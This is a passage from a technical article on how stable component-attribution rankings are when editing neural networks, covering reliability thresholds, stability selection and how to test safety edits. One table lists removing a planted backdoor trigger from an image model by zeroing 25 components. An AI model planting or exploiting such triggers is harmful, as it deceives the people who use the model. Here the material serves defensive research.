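$$\tau_c = \frac{\mu_c(\text{target}) - \mu_c(\text{other})}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_c^2(\text{target})}{n_{\text{target}}} + \dfrac{\sigma_c^2(\text{other})}{n_{\text{other}}}}}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the mean and variance of component $c$'s scores over $n$ examples. A component ranks high if its effect is specific to the target and consistent across examples. One strange example can raise the mean, but it also raises the variance, which gives some protection against the heavy-tailed noise in the invented model.

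The edits simply set the chosen components to zero:

| Goal | Components zeroed | Accuracy on target images |
|---|---|---|
| forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% → 20% |
| improve the worst group in a bird dataset | 210 of 22,720 | 64% → 83% |
| improve the worst group in a face dataset | 26 of 22,720 | 47% → 85% |
| ignore a planted trigger | 25 of 2,306 | 37% → 84% |
| ignore misleading text on images | 300 (0.4%) | 51% → 89% |

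Most of these edits had little effect on other images, although the face edit lowered overall accuracy by 5%. Unlike Wang and Veitch's edits, these involved no training, and eight random filters would be very unlikely to ruin one class and spare the other 999.

Editing a handful of components was enough to remove a behaviour, whether that meant forgetting a class or ignoring a trigger. These behaviours may depend on a few filters that every route passes through. A planted trigger is especially simple because it is always the same blue square. The fence edit was also incomplete, since the classifier still recognised one fence in five. Its lower accuracy doesn't show that the model had lost the information needed to relearn the class.

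## How much reliability to require

Anyone planning an edit has to decide when a ranking is reliable enough to use. Most of the familiar thresholds come from psychological and medical testing, where people seldom use scores to pick one item in a hundred.

### Where the usual thresholds come from

Researchers often cite a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally for the rule that a reliability of 0.70 is adequate. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) reports that Nunnally accepted 0.70 only in the early stages of research, to save time and effort, and recommended 0.80 for basic research. For important decisions about individual people, he set a minimum of 0.90 and preferred 0.95. The 1967 edition had accepted 0.50 or 0.60 for early research.

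Nunnally justified the higher standard by the error in a single score. The standard deviation of that error is $\sigma_X\sqrt{1-R}$, where $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $R$ is their reliability. At a reliability of 0.90, it is still $0.32\sigma_X$, enough to move many people across a pass mark.

Many researchers interpret the intraclass correlation using the bands proposed in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016): poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that. Koo and Li stress that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. They apply the bands to the 95% confidence interval instead of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.93 with an interval from 0.88 to 0.97 counts as "good to excellent".

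Generalizability studies don't agree on a threshold either. *A Longitudinal Study on Development and Validation of the Prostate Cancer Scale* accepts coefficients above 0.6, *Direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS) assessment in diagnostic gastroscopy* describes 0.70 as generally accepted, and *Generalizability of High Frequency Oscillation Evaluations in the Ripple Band*, a study of how reviewers rate brain recordings, uses 0.8. In AI evaluation, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) treats 0.70 as adequate for decisions about groups and 0.80 for decisions about individual models, though Nunnally's standard would require at least 0.90 for individual models.

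The choice of coefficient can decide whether a measurement meets a reliability threshold. A worked example in NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025) has a universe-score variance of 0.25 and an error variance of 0.09 for ordering and 0.12 for level. The generalizability coefficient is $0.25/0.34 = 0.74$ and the dependability coefficient is $0.25/0.37 = 0.68$. With a threshold of 0.70, these scores would be reliable enough for a top-k rule but not for a fixed cutoff like the one in Steer2Edit.

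Two groups of researchers have proposed thresholds for results about model internals. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap resamples is above 0.8, but they leave a principled figure to further discussion. For feature scores, Van der Ben and colleagues propose requiring an intraclass correlation of at least 0.5 and a top-k overlap of at least twice the chance level. They call this a minimum condition, not a guarantee of validity. Both proposals are suggestions about when to trust a reported result, not rules from a standards body or an AI company about when to edit a model.

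### What 0.8 means on each scale

A reliability of 0.8 and a Jaccard index of 0.8 are very different requirements. Two lists of equal length with a Jaccard index of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their components, so lists with an index of 0.8 share $1.6/1.8 = 89\%$. The table shows the expected overlap between two repetitions at each level of reliability, if the scores are normally distributed.

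| Reliability | Share of top 1% in common | Jaccard index, top 1% | Jaccard index, top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 38% | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 54% | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 67% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.995 | 89% | 0.81 | 0.88 |

A ranking that meets Nunnally's standard for basic research falls far short of the standard for circuits. Even a reliability of 0.95, the highest figure in the textbook, gives an index of only 0.50 for the top 1%. Testing in other fields has the same problem. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how hospitals assess nurses, reports that sorting people into tenths was unreliable even with a generalizability coefficient of 0.90. Under the normal model, two repetitions of an assessment with that coefficient would agree on only 69% of the top tenth.

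The overlap condition of van der Ben and colleagues, twice the chance level, is at the other extreme. For a top-1% list, that is an index of 0.01, which a selector with a reliability of about 0.1 would reach. Their other condition, a correlation of 0.5, would give an index of 0.07, or 14 times chance.

These differences greatly affect how many scores a study needs. In the invented G-study of a diffusion model, suppose that the model always runs 50 timesteps and the scores average over all of them. A reliability of 0.80 then takes 16 prompts and 2 seeds, or 1,600 scores per component. A Jaccard index of 0.8 for the top 1% takes about 700 prompts and 90 seeds, or more than 3 million scores per component. A far smaller study could be enough if there is a clear gap in scores at the cut, so it makes sense to check for one before computing more scores.

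Bootstrap resampling adds a complication, because all the resamples come from one set of prompts and repeat its accidents. If scores from new prompts would correlate at $R$, scores from two resamples correlate at about

$$\frac{1}{2-R}.$$

At $R = 0.80$, the correlation between resamples is 0.83, and the difference hardly matters. But scores that are pure noise, with $R = 0$, would still correlate at 0.5 between resamples. Their top-1% lists would have an overlap index 14 times the chance level, although new prompts would produce unrelated lists. Pure noise would therefore pass a threshold of twice the chance level, though not one as strict as 0.8. Comparing two halves of the data that share no prompts avoids the problem.

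### Stability selection

Another approach is to ask how often each component makes the list, instead of how well whole lists match. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, developed it for problems such as finding the few genes that affect a trait. Applied to model components, it works as follows:

1. Draw half of the prompts at random.
2. Score the components on that half and select the top $q$.
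3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the components that made the list in at least a share $\pi$ of the repetitions.

With attribution scores, the repetitions need almost no extra computation. A researcher can store each component's score on each prompt and then average the scores over different halves of the prompts. For the 1.4 million weight rows of LLaMA-3.1-8B and 700 prompts, the stored scores would take up about 4 gigabytes.

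In one test, Meinshausen and Bühlmann took data on 4,088 genes and scrambled the values of all but six. A standard regression method, tuned for prediction, selected 14 scrambled genes. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all among the six unscrambled ones.

The method comes with a limit on $V$, the number of irrelevant components that it keeps. With $p$ components in total, the expected number is

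$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,p}.$$

For $p = 10{,}000$, $q = 100$ and $\pi = 0.9$, the limit is $10{,}000/(0.8 \times 10{,}000) = 1.25$. Lowering $\pi$ to 0.6 raises the limit to 5.

When the prompts are split into two halves, an irrelevant component makes the top 100 of 10,000 with probability 0.01 in each half, and therefore in both halves with probability 0.0001. Over many such splits, a component that makes 90% of all the lists must make both lists in at least 80% of the splits, because each split produces two lists and each miss rules out at most one split. For an irrelevant component, the share of splits in which it makes both lists averages 0.0001, so the probability that this share reaches 0.8 is at most $0.0001/0.8 = 0.000125$. With 10,000 components, the expected number of irrelevant ones that make 90% of the lists is therefore at most 1.25.

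This argument assumes that the selector does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant components are exchangeable, which roughly means that each is equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that the second assumption is stronger than one would wish. It is especially doubtful for neural networks, because a score that favours large activations will select some irrelevant neurons nearly every time and others never. It is also unclear which components count as irrelevant, since hardly any has an effect of exactly zero.

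Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by always using the two complementary halves of each split. Their limit applies to components with a low chance of selection, whether or not these are irrelevant. In the example, if components with at most a 1% chance fill 60 of the 100 places in a typical list, the method will keep at most $0.01/0.8 \times 60 = 0.75$ of them on average. But stability selection does not protect against a biased score, because a useless neuron that the score selects every time has a high chance of selection and so falls outside the limit.

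The protection against chance is also weak for large selections. If each list contains a fraction $k$ of the components, the limit on chance selections is $k/(2\pi-1)$ of the list's length. With $\pi = 0.9$, that is 1.25% for a top-1% list and 19% for a top-15% list like the one Kasliwal and colleagues used.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that cutoffs from 0.6 to 0.9 gave very similar results. That should hold for components when a few of them stand out clearly. When the scores fall off gradually, the cutoff matters a great deal. Suppose that 10,000 components have normal scores with a reliability of 0.80 over all the prompts, and each half selects 100. The method would keep about this many:

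- $\pi = 0.9$: 9 components
- $\pi = 0.6$: 39 components
- $\pi = 0.2$: 149 components

About 93% of the nine would belong to the true top 1%, compared with 53% of the components that a plain top-1% rule selects. The nine are a good list for studying a mechanism, but editing only nine components may not be enough to change the model's behaviour.

An edit meant to remove a behaviour may need a low cutoff, because missing a component can be worse than including a useless one. Shah and Samworth also prove a bound on how many frequently selected components the method leaves out. With a cutoff of 0.2, among components that have more than a 90% chance of selection, the method leaves out on average at most a sixth as many as selection on a single half of the data would.

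Like other resampling checks, the frequencies can't show how a template that isn't in the data would affect the results. Drawing whole templates, with a new seed each time, would test reliability better than drawing single prompts. But a dataset with four templates allows only six different halves, so the researcher would need to write more templates first.

### Does a working edit need a stable ranking?

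One could object that all these thresholds measure the wrong thing, since a stable ranking is neither necessary nor sufficient for a working edit. The refusal edits support this objection, because LRP and IG chose largely different rows and both installed refusal, while the edit based on mean activation reduced refusal even though that ranking was very stable.

The objection is right for a single finished edit. Once someone has changed the weights, a new ranking of components does not alter how the edited model behaves. Only tests of that model can show whether the edit works.

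A strict minimum for reliability could do harm. A reviewer who required a rank correlation of 0.99 between batches on Llama-3.1-8B would have accepted mean activation and Wanda and rejected the two scores that produced useful edits. The 1994 edition of Nunnally's textbook, which Lance and colleagues quote, warns readers to "never switch to a less valid measure simply because it is more reliable".

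A test of a safety edit covers only the conditions someone thought to include, and a reliability study can show which ones to include. If the selected components change when the template changes, prompts from new templates are an obvious place to look for failures. If they change with the seed but not with the template, repeating the edit with another seed is more urgent than testing many more templates.

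Success in a test is also weak evidence that the ranking is stable. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) compared many ways of interpreting models of tabular data in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* and found no association between the accuracy of a model's predictions and the stability of its interpretations. Edits to language models are a different case, but there is no obvious reason to expect a closer connection.

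How much reliability to require therefore depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| This edit works | Tests of the finished model on new prompts, including harmless ones and general tasks |
| The ranking helped | The same tests on random layer-matched edits that went through an equally long search |
| The method will work again | Several complete repetitions, each with new prompts, seeds and selections |
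| These components carry the behaviour | A stable selection across all random facets, support from exact patching, and tests that edit only these components or leave only these intact |

The first claim requires enough test prompts but no minimum reliability for the ranking. If none of 300 independent prompts produces the unwanted behaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is 1%. The second claim requires at least 19 random controls, the fewest that can give a $p$-value of 0.05.

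Showing that a method will work again takes more effort than showing that it worked once. Even after 20 repetitions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 14%. Repetitions matter more when the ranking has low reliability, because each one may edit different components.

Only the claim about components requires a Jaccard index of roughly 0.8, and even then stability is not enough, because a stable score may still be biased. For example, the LRP and IG edits are each evidence that a particular edit can install refusal, but neither list of components can be the complete set that carries it.

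### A proposed procedure

The steps below are a proposal that combines these methods. The numbers are starting points rather than validated limits.

1. **Define the conditions.** Before scoring anything, write down which kinds of prompts, contrasts, seeds and timesteps the edit should cover, and which of the four claims the study is meant to support.

2. **Run a pilot G-study.** Cross about ten prompt templates with several seeds and, for an image generator, several timesteps. Koo and Li suggest at least three raters, but three templates are too few. If the components all react to a template together, the 95% interval for the template variance would run from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. With ten templates, it would run from about half to just over three times. Calculate the coefficients for the components near the likely cut as well as for the whole model.

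3. **Use a D-study to plan the scoring.** For an edit that depends on the total effect of many components, aim for a reliability of 0.80, since the earlier selection model gives such an edit 89% of the best possible effect. An edit that must find nearly all of the important components would need about 0.99. If that is out of reach, select more components or use a method that doesn't depend on the ranking. Judge the design by the lower end of its interval. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the estimate was 0.251, yet 18.4% of the bootstrap samples gave a coefficient above 0.70, so a pilot of that size can't settle whether a design is good enough.

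4. **Calculate selection frequencies.** Use about 50 pairs of complementary halves, drawing whole templates and new seeds. Report the overlap between the halves next to the overlap of random layer-matched sets. To install a behaviour or study a mechanism, keep components with frequencies above 0.6 to 0.9. To remove a behaviour, start at about 0.2 and check how much damage the larger edit does.

5. **Test the edit on held-out prompts.** Include templates and kinds of harm that played no part in the scoring. Put at least 19 random layer-matched selections through the same search, and test the resulting edits on the same held-out prompts.

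An edit that a company will deploy should face stricter tests than one in a research paper. It would be reasonable to repeat the whole selection at least five times and edit a separate copy of the model with each result. If one copy fails, its prompts and selected components may reveal a weakness that the others share. The tests should also include adversarial prompts and harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the edit removes knowledge from an openly released model, they should also include an attempt to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning.

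The company would also have to repeat the behavioural tests whenever it retrains the model, and repeat the scoring if it plans to make the edit again. If the finished edit passes the tests but the selected components keep changing, the company could still deploy it. However, it should not tell users or regulators that it has found the part of the model responsible for the behaviour.
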